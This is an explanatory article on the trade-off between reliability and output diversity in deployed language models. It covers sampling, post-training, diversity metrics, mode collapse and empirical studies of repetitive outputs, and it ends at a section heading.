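# The trade-off between reliability and output diversity in deployed language models

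## What do reliability and diversity mean for a language model?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and most people use them through assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to respond well to requests. The further training makes each answer more likely to be correct or acceptable. It also tends to make the model's answers to the same request more alike, so ten people who ask for a short story may get ten similar stories. Researchers call this the trade-off between reliability and diversity. Both words have several meanings, and whether the two aims conflict depends a good deal on which meanings one uses.

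### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

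$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each sampled token changes the probabilities for the next one, so a small early difference can grow. If a model asked to suggest a pet gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.2 when it names the animal, about seven in ten answers will describe dogs. Output diversity is a property of the whole distribution of possible answers, so an observer can only estimate it by asking the same question many times.

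A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 test in which the company asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers varied because of the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When the company fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

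### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The Allen Institute for AI trained the base version on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two shorter stages of further text prediction. A base model continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties.

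Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to give those answers high probability, token by token. From this the model learns the form of a conversation, in which it answers the question and stops. To the same prompt about 2006, the assistant Tülu 3 405B replies in two sentences, in Lambert's example, with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, called Think, went through about 2.3 million SFT examples that two other models had written, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

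In preference training, human raters, or a model standing in for them, mark the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those judgements and then adjust the assistant so that its answers get high predicted scores. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers skip the second model and directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify.

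A program can judge the responses to some requests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model receives a fixed reward if a program finds its answer correct and nothing otherwise. The method suits maths problems and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

Post-training is all the training that follows the base stage. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as its typical methods. The order varies. The developers of Apertus 1.5 ran reinforcement learning before DPO (*Represented but misread*, 2026), and one branch of Olmo 3, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to RLVR. The Allen Institute released a version of Olmo 3 from every stage, so researchers can compare the model's answers before and after each one.

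### What counts as reliable

A user who gets one answer to a question wants that answer to be acceptable. This is single-attempt reliability. It differs from the ability to produce a good answer at all, which researchers measure with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that every version of Olmo 3 they tested produced a correct answer within 16 attempts on 94–97% of problems. On a single attempt, the base model was right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%.

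Engineers often use "reliability" to mean consistency. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) considers whether a system that runs the same task several times reaches the same result by a similar course. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides a consistency score for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. The score is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that either always succeeds or always fails.

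Reliability can also mean staying within limits. A model that fills in database records has to return valid fields every time, whatever they contain, and a model that gives medical advice must not recommend a dangerous dose. Rabanser and colleagues measure the share of tasks in which an agent breaks no rule and, separately, how severe the violations are. They leave both measures out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may still do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

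Reliability is by definition the opposite of diversity only when it means consistency, in the sense of giving the same answer each time. Suppose a model is asked for one of the 25 prime numbers below 100. A model that picks each with equal probability is always right, and its answers are as varied as correctness allows. A model that always replies "7" is equally reliable on a single attempt, and a model that always replies "9" is always wrong. All three score 1 for outcome consistency, because that score depends only on whether each attempt succeeds or fails. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes the same steps each time. This is a much stricter requirement, and they accept that it may be unwelcome in open-ended creative work.

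How much correct answers can vary depends on the request. Correct answers to a question about the capital of France can differ only in wording. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) sorts tasks by whether variation in the answers is a fault or a virtue, and observes that one request can call for both consistency and variation. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs facts about drugs and safe doses that stay the same in every answer, and also a wide range of treatments to consider. Nothing in the definitions of reliability and diversity prevents a model from having both, but whether training produces both is an empirical question.

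### Wording, meaning and viewpoint

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had crowdworkers write sets of replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. In one set, the replies range from "pretty much everything" to "nothing, really". In another, the replies all mean "not much" but are worded differently. Both sets are diverse in wording, but only the first is diverse in meaning, or semantically diverse.

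Diversity of viewpoint is distinct from diversity of argument. Ten answers on whether to lower the voting age could make ten different arguments for the same side. Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures capture statistical spread but not the presence of different perspectives. They warn that a model could lose whole viewpoints while keeping plenty of spread.

Diversity can also be measured within a model, by comparing repeated answers from one system, or between models, by comparing answers from different systems. A user who switches assistants in search of a fresh idea depends on diversity between models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models answer open-ended requests 50 times each, and picked out groups of the 50 most similar answers. On average, a group contained answers from about eight models, whereas each group would have come from a single model if every model had its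 own way of answering. Dhingra adds variety within a single answer. A reply that lists five options is more varied than a reply with one, even if the model lists the same five every time.

### Measuring diversity with four answers

Suppose a user asks four times for something to do on a rainy Sunday and gets these answers:

- Watch a film at home.
- Stay in and see a movie.
- Put on a good film.
- Bake some bread.

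Most readers would count two ideas, one of which comes up three times.

The oldest common measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. These answers contain 19 words, 16 of them different, so distinct-1 is 16/19, or 0.84. Their 15 two-word runs are all different, so distinct-2 is 1, the highest possible score. Distinct-n measures only variety of wording, not of meaning. It also falls as answers get longer, because common words recur, so some researchers use a version that corrects for the repeats expected by chance.

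Mean embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two answers is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and the measure is the average over all pairs. Suppose for simplicity that the film answers have distance 0 from one another and distance 1 from the bread. Three of the six pairs then have distance 0 and three have distance 1, so the mean is 0.5. The weakness of this average is that each additional idea raises it by less. In a large sample split evenly among m unrelated ideas, it equals 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two ideas, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

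Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took their remedy from ecology, where researchers describe a population by its effective number of species. One writes the similarity of every pair among n answers into a matrix $K$, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, and computes

$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

When every similarity is either 0 or 1, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of answers that express each idea. Here they are 3/4 and 1/4, which gives a score of about 1.75, so the set is as diverse as 1.75 completely different answers. The score is below 2 because one idea is more common than the other. Doubling the number of equally common ideas doubles the score.

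| Four answers | Distinct-2 | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Watch a film at home", four times | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Three film answers and the bread | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Four unrelated activities | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Four unrelated strings of random words | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The Vendi score depends heavily on the similarity function used. A real embedding model might give the film answers a similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0.2 to the bread. The mean distance would stay at 0.5, but the Vendi score would rise to about 2.5, even though the set still contains two ideas. Scores from different embedding models are therefore hard to compare.

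A worse problem is that nonsense scores as diverse. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, had GPT-4-turbo write sets of four sentences around a few given words. When they asked for grammatical nonsense instead of sensible sentences, mean embedding distance rose from 0.27 to 0.42 and one form of the Vendi score rose from 2.0 to 2.6. Embedding measures were still better than self-BLEU, which measures overlapping runs of words. On GPT-4-turbo's sentences, they agreed with a GPT-4o judge about which of two sets was more diverse in 76–81% of cases, while self-BLEU did no better than chance. The judge agreed with human raters only 80.6% of the time. Tevet and Berant found the opposite bias in people, who gave low diversity scores to varied but poor-quality sets in pilot tests.

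The usual precaution is to measure quality alongside diversity, as Friedman and Dieng advise, or to count only the variety among good answers, as Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. Using more than one diversity measure also helps. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), one artificial collection of texts had the most even spread of words in the benchmark even though its samples overlapped completely.

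Any similarity figure also needs a baseline, because two answers to the same request resemble each other partly by sharing a subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier study compared such answers with answers to unrelated requests, which makes almost any model look repetitive. They found that much of the reported sameness disappeared with a stricter baseline, though some remained.

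### Mode collapse and model collapse

A mode is an answer, or a cluster of similar answers, to which a model gives high probability. In mode collapse, a model concentrates its probability on one or a few modes even though other good answers exist. The term was already used for generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, applies it to the loss of variety after post-training. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France has not collapsed, because there is no other good answer. Collapse also comes in degrees. If a model asked what to do on a rainy Sunday suggested a film 97 times in 100 and baking bread the other three, both modes would remain, but the effective number of answers would be 1.14.

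Mode collapse is easily confused with model collapse, the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models. In model collapse, the rarer kinds of text progressively disappear over successive generations, a finding that Karouzos and colleagues credit to work by Shumailov and others in 2024. Mode collapse can occur during the post-training of a single model, and that model may well write better individual answers than its base model. When Karouzos and colleagues had a model judge short stories, it preferred those of the fully trained Olmo 3 assistants to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, while the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts had dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6.

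## How varied are the outputs of deployed models?

The drop from 6.9 different stories to about 2.6 comes from a single family of open models. Other researchers have tested assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies, mostly models from 2024 and 2025. The newest models named in the studies include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already have successors.

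### Repetition within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4. They used GPT-4o to pick out the 26,070 that allow many good answers. Of these, 58% asked for creative content and 15% for help with brainstorming. The researchers tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and versions of Alibaba's Qwen from early 2025. For 100 of the open-ended requests, they drew 50 answers from each model at temperature 1 and used an embedding model to measure the similarity of every pair of answers.

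On this scale, identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered one request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models were almost as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models, which come from the same company, wrote the same motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o come from different companies, but their descriptions of an iPhone case both contained the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

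Newer models score about the same. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, for metaphors about 12 topics, and the average similarity between responses from the same model was 0.805. The comparison is rough because Jiang used different requests, but a large improvement in newer models would probably have shown up.

A similarity of 0.8 is harder to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had objected to using unrelated requests as a baseline, used Jiang's data to examine pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request. The models therefore do repeat ideas, but a score of 0.8 is much closer to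 the score for two different ideas than the contrast with 0.1 suggests. In an October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison with unrelated requests as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

Jiang found about eight models in each group of similar answers. Completely distinct models would give a count of one, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the count would be about 22 if the answers carried no trace of which model wrote them. The models therefore overlap a good deal, but each still has distinctive patterns in its answers.

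Counting ideas directly avoids the problem of scale. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to record what each metaphor compared time to. It was a river in 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 of Jiang's models, and in 80.5% of 750 answers from the 15 newer models. Some of the newer answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave just one, the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so this is close to a worst case. No one knows how often people would choose the river, which has been a common image for time since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online for metaphors, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

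### Counting different answers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, collected human answers, though from a small group. They wrote 100 requests, took another 1,000 from real conversations, and had 20 models answer each one ten times at temperature 1. Two answers counted as different only if a user who had seen one would gain something from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names did not count. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model to apply it. The model's labels matched theirs on 79% of 100 further pairs, so the counts of different answers are approximate.

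Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.76 different answers out of ten, compared with 1.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.88 for GPT-4o. Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 handwritten requests, and their answers as a group varied more than those of most of the leading models. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five printed examples. Asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, the eight people named seven different winners, while GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four answers out of five. GPT-4o's five rolls of an imaginary 20-sided die were all between 13 and 17.

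The comparison is between one model and eight people, which matters for the car recommendations. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person would probably recommend the same car every time, and that a user may want a consistent recommendation. That consistency becomes a problem when millions of people consult the same model. These reasons for consistency don't apply to the die.

Character names in fiction are easier to score, because two characters either share a name or do not. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, some with ordinary prompts and the rest with various remedies for repetition. Their measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same first name. If name $i$ belongs to $c_i$ of the $N$ characters, this is

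$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

With ordinary prompts the average was 7.3%, about as much repetition as a writer would produce by picking each name at random from a list of 14. Names such as Elara and Elias recur across models, although each model and language has its own mix of names. A reasoning mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers, did not change the variety of names. In four of the five model families that accept images, stories written from a picture had somewhat less repetition than stories written from text.

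### Do larger models repeat themselves more?

*NoveltyBench* found that larger models produced less varied outputs than smaller ones within several families, though one might expect the opposite because larger models have absorbed more text. The table shows the open models whose size is public, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Model | Utility (maximum 10) | Different answers out of 10 |
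|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

The utility column combines variety with quality. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who reads one answer and then asks for another with probability $p = 0.8$ each time. A repeated answer is worth nothing to this user, and a new one is worth its quality score, which runs from 1 to 10 and comes from a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings. If the ten answers are worth $v_1$ to $v_{10}$, the utility is their weighted average, in which later answers count for less because the user is less likely to reach them:

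$$U = \frac{v_1 + p\,v_2 + p^2 v_3 + \dots + p^9 v_{10}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^9}$$

A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score only 2.24. The smallest Llama model gave 6.74 different answers on average but scored only 2.81, so many of those answers must have been poor. The smallest Gemma model, however, gave more varied answers than the larger Gemma models and also scored higher, so its extra variety was useful to the hypothetical user.

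The pattern has exceptions. Llama 3.1 405B was more varied than Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-4o was slightly more varied than its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, which scored 2.65. The Llama models belong to different releases, so they differ in more than size.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of model size from that of post-training by comparing base models with the official assistants made from them. The comparison covers Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers computed how evenly the labels were spread. Larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger assistants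 told less varied stories than smaller ones. Every assistant's stories were much less varied than those of its base model.

Size alone therefore did not make the stories alike. The gap in variety between base models and assistants emerged during post-training and was widest in the largest models. Asking an assistant to brainstorm before writing did not remove the trend. When the researchers asked for several stories in one reply, variety in the Llama assistants stayed roughly level as size increased, but it was still lower than in the base models. The 2026 study tested models from 2024, and neither it nor *NoveltyBench* shows whether the trend continues in the much larger assistants that companies sell today.

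### Dice, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks where doing well requires unpredictable outputs. These tasks rule out an explanation that most tests of variety leave open, that a model with narrow outputs has simply settled on the best answer. The paper compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each: Meta's own assistant and three stages of Tülu 3.

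When base models were asked 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10, their answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. Meta's assistant answered 7 most of the time, and people also tend to pick 7 when asked for a random number. By a standard measure, the post-trained assistants' answers were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. A random sequence of ten such numbers most often contains three repeats. The base models matched this, but the assistants, like people, tended to avoid repeats and most often produced none.

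A chatbot can call a random-number program, so West and Potts also tried games in which a predictable player loses. In rock paper scissors, the opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always played the move that beats the most likely one. A perfectly random player breaks even against this opponent. Per 100 rounds, losses exceeded wins by 15 for the 70B base model, 21 for Tülu 3 after SFT alone, and 50 for Meta's assistant. In a hiding game where a random player would finish 71 points ahead, the base model finished 51 ahead and Meta's assistant finished 38 behind. All the post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, but the base models did not consistently show this pattern.

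Larger models again did worse in one respect, since the single numbers produced by the 70B models were less evenly spread than those produced by the 8B models. This time, the same was true of the base models. The finding that larger base models are more varied therefore holds for the stories that Springer and colleagues collected, but not for every kind of output.

In a small test of poetry, online workers recognized the base model's originality but mostly preferred the assistants' poems. West and Potts collected 60 four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones from the 70B base model and two assistants built from it. The workers made 720 comparisons, judging separately which poems were more original, which were more pleasant and which they preferred. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on each of the four topics, but never the one judged most pleasant. It wrote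 the most preferred poem on one topic, but its poems had the lowest typical rank for preference. Preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08).

### When raters disagree

The poems raise a difficulty for anyone who uses human preferences to train or grade a model, since people may like different answers equally well on average. Preference datasets typically contain only a few judgements of each item, but Jiang and colleagues collected 25. For each of 50 open-ended requests, people rated 15 answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of answers, which produced 31,250 judgements in total. Raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better, sometimes splitting almost evenly.

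The researchers then checked whether automatic scores agreed with the average human rating. They used six reward models, four judge models (language models instructed to grade answers) and the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the answers. Agreement was noticeably weaker where raters disagreed with each other and where answers were of similar quality. Some of this is unavoidable, because any scorer will correlate less well with human ratings that are close together. But if a reward model scores one answer above others that raters consider equally good, an assistant trained with it will learn to favour that answer.

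### What readers get

These tests mostly repeat a single request. Users ask about the same subject in many ways, and this variety may draw out more of what a model knows. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested this with 27 systems: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They asked about each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, in 200 different wordings. Another model broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped the claims with the same meaning.

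For each topic, the researchers computed the effective number of different claims, using the same formula as the Vendi score with similarities of 0 or 1. A system that makes many rare claims needs a larger sample before those claims appear, so samples of equal size would understate its diversity relative to narrower systems. The researchers therefore trimmed each sample until all covered the same estimated share of what their systems could produce. As a baseline, they applied the same process to up to 40 pages from a Google search for the topic.

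The search pages contained an average of 3,110 effectively different claims per topic, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied model. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, mistakenly gives 18.7% as GPT-5's shortfall relative to search, which was about 16%. The true gap is probably wider than either figure, because the search sample was often too small to trim and so missed more of its rare claims.

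Most models were much further behind. A statistical model fitted to all the results gives an estimate for a typical system of about 940 claims from memory and about 1,600 with retrieved web pages. Small models again produced more varied claims than large ones. Still, the range of claims widened over the three years of releases in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 and Gemma 3 had the largest gains over their previous generations.

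To see whose knowledge the models repeat, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about topics tied to eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the claims covered the English articles significantly better than the local-language ones. For the other three, there was no significant difference. The requests were in English, so the result does not show what users who write in other languages would get.

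Nobody checked whether the claims were true, so a model that invents facts would look more varied than one that does not. The figures also describe the range of claims available to a whole population of users. How much of that range one person sees depends on how many pages or answers they read, and hardly anyone reads 40 search results about a topic or asks a chatbot about it 200 times.

### What writers produce

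Writers who use a chatbot to polish their drafts supply their own content, so any loss of diversity should appear mainly in style. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied this in more than 880,000 texts. The paper's headline figure, a 21–50% fall in the variance of writing complexity, comes from an experiment on a small part of those texts.

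The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, including 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers. The instructions were neutral, such as to improve clarity or fluency. The texts' complexity scores varied 21–50% less after rewriting, depending on the model and the collection. The meaning barely changed, as the similarity between the original and rewritten text, measured with an embedding model, was above 0.95 in 87% of cases.

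The change in style removed information about the writers. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), programs that infer a writer's personal characteristics from text were six percentage points less accurate after the models rewrote the text. For example, the link between pronouns and extraversion weakened, while the link between negative words and neuroticism remained. The three models are now old, and it is unclear whether current ones reduce variation in style as much.

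In the other part of the study, Sourati and colleagues looked for the same change in published writing. They followed about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 abstracts month by month from 2018, and used a detector to estimate how many AI had written. In all three collections, the variance of writing complexity fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The variance among abstracts had already been falling, but the decline became nearly three times as steep.

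The evidence that AI caused the fall is weaker. The share of AI-written text in earlier months helped to predict later variance in the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not in the news articles. The Reddit test used data from the previous 20 months in a series of only 83 months, which leaves little data to estimate so many effects. The experiment shows that polishing text with a chatbot can make styles more alike, and the published texts are consistent with this having happened on a large scale.

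### The forecast of knowledge collapse

Some researchers expect the effects to build up until people have lost access to much of what humanity knows. Wright and colleagues call this "knowledge collapse", a term they take from Andrew Peterson, who described a future in which people access human knowledge through an increasingly narrow set of views. They worry that people will give up search for chatbots, and that less common claims will then reach fewer and fewer readers. As models write more of the web, the pages that chatbots retrieve would also become less varied.

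No study described here measured a collapse of this kind. Wright and colleagues measured what models produce, and Sourati and colleagues measured how people write, but neither team tracked what people know or believe. In the University of Copenhagen release, Dustin Wright says that people are largely "exposed to the same information over and over again". He infers this from the models' answers, since his team did not observe any users. For the forecast to come true, people would have to stop consulting other sources, and their knowledge would have to shrink as a result. The range of the models' claims widened between late 2022 and 2025, which is evidence against the forecast. However, part of the models' variety comes from retrieved pages, and that part would be lost if models came to write most of those pages.

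## Why can a more reliable model be a narrower one?

Most people who ask a chatbot for something read just one answer. A parent who asks for a bedtime story and gets a pleasant one cannot tell that thousands of other parents got nearly the same story. A developer who wants to please that parent has good reason to improve each answer but much less reason to check how the answers differ.

### The user who takes the first answer

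People tend to write short requests. In the conversations behind *ThoughtTrace* (2026), the median user message is 13 tokens, or about ten words, while typical replies are about 561 tokens. People write little even when a lot is at stake. In the legal-aid chatbot trial reported in *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), 1,252 people submitted 3,847 queries with a median length of 117 characters, roughly one sentence. Many different replies would fit a request that short, so the model's tendencies determine most of what the user gets.

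The answers are also hard to check. A model that answers from memory gives the reader no source to consult, which *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) calls the "source barrier", and a model that does cite sources may misrepresent them. Many readers don't look at the sources anyway. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of participants hovering over cited sources, at about 22%, and clicking on them, at about 12%. Participants were still mostly satisfied with the answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people working on challenging tasks accepted a model's first answer without asking anything further.

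People describe themselves as more careful than this. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and about 75% of those who answered the question said they check AI output at least some of the time. The two findings are compatible, since someone who checks one answer in ten also checks "some of the time". Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found that users built on earlier replies instead of just accepting the first one in 85.7% of 9,830 conversations from January 2026. This seems like stronger counter-evidence, but Anthropic sampled only conversations with several exchanges, and following up on a reply is different from generating a new one. A parent who asks for a shorter version of the story gets the same story in fewer words, and never sees the other stories the model might have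 written.

The lay user of this argument is therefore a simplification, but a reasonable one: someone who writes a short prompt, takes the first answer, cannot easily check it and does not ask for another. To this person a model is worth the average quality of a single answer. If $r(x,y)$ is the quality of answer $y$ to request $x$, and $P$ gives the model's probabilities, that average is

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

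Varied outputs help users who can generate several and choose among them. A novelist may generate twenty opening lines and keep the best, and a programmer may run tests on ten candidate programs. A lay user who sees only one answer gains nothing from the alternatives, and if some of the model's answers are bad, this user has no way to avoid them.

### What InstructGPT's raters compared

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early example of a model trained on this principle. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and from such pairs the researchers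 trained a reward model, which gives one number to one answer. If raters preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training minimized

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that a rater would prefer $y_w$. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model received a prompt, gave one answer and got one score for it.

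The raters therefore saw several answers to the same prompt and could have noticed if all nine were alike. But they had no way to record it, because the rankings captured only which answers were better. When the contractors graded the finished models, they noted twelve properties that each describe a single answer, including its overall quality, whether it followed the instruction and whether it gave harmful advice.

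By these standards the training worked very well. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should stick to a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that InstructGPT models were "more reliable and easier to control". More than half of the prompts in the ranking data asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which can have many good answers.

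### A request with three good answers

Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner, and a model suggests lentil soup, mushroom risotto, vegetable curry and chicken pie, each a quarter of the time. The first three are equally good, and the chicken pie is wrong. The table shows how reliability and variety change with these probabilities.

| What the model suggests | Single-attempt reliability | Effective number of dishes |
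|---|---|---|
| Soup, risotto, curry or chicken pie, 25% each | 75% | 4 |
| Soup, risotto or curry, one third each | 100% | 3 |
| Soup every time | 100% | 1 |
| Soup 75%, chicken pie 25% | 75% | 1.75 |

Training that removes only the chicken pie raises reliability from 75% to 100%. The effective number of dishes falls from 4 to 3, but users who want a vegetarian dinner lose nothing. Also removing the risotto and the curry makes the model much narrower but leaves its reliability at 100%. The last row shows that a model can also lose variety without becoming more reliable.

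If a good answer scores 1 and a bad one 0, the average score for this request is

$$J = P(\text{soup}) + P(\text{risotto}) + P(\text{curry})$$

Because only the sum matters, variety itself neither raises nor lowers the score, and any small difference between the good answers can decide the outcome. If the reward model gives soup 1.01 instead of 1, a model that always suggests soup scores 1.01, while one that rotates among the three dishes scores about 1.003. The gain is less than 1%, but a training method that maximised the score would produce a model that always suggests soup.

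InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another in only about 73% of comparisons, which suggests that many of the answers they compared were close in quality. When two answers are equally good, raters probably tend to prefer the more familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias.

Reliability and variety really do conflict when some answers are more likely to work than others. Suppose 98% of the model's soup recipes work, against 95% of its risottos and 92% of its curries. Always suggesting soup gives a reliability of 98%, while rotating evenly among the three gives 95%. A developer who serves lay users might reasonably decide that the variety isn't worth a drop of three percentage points. The conflict would disappear if the model's risotto and curry recipes were as reliable as its soups, so it reflects the model's current abilities rather than a necessary trade-off.

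### Does theory force the trade-off?

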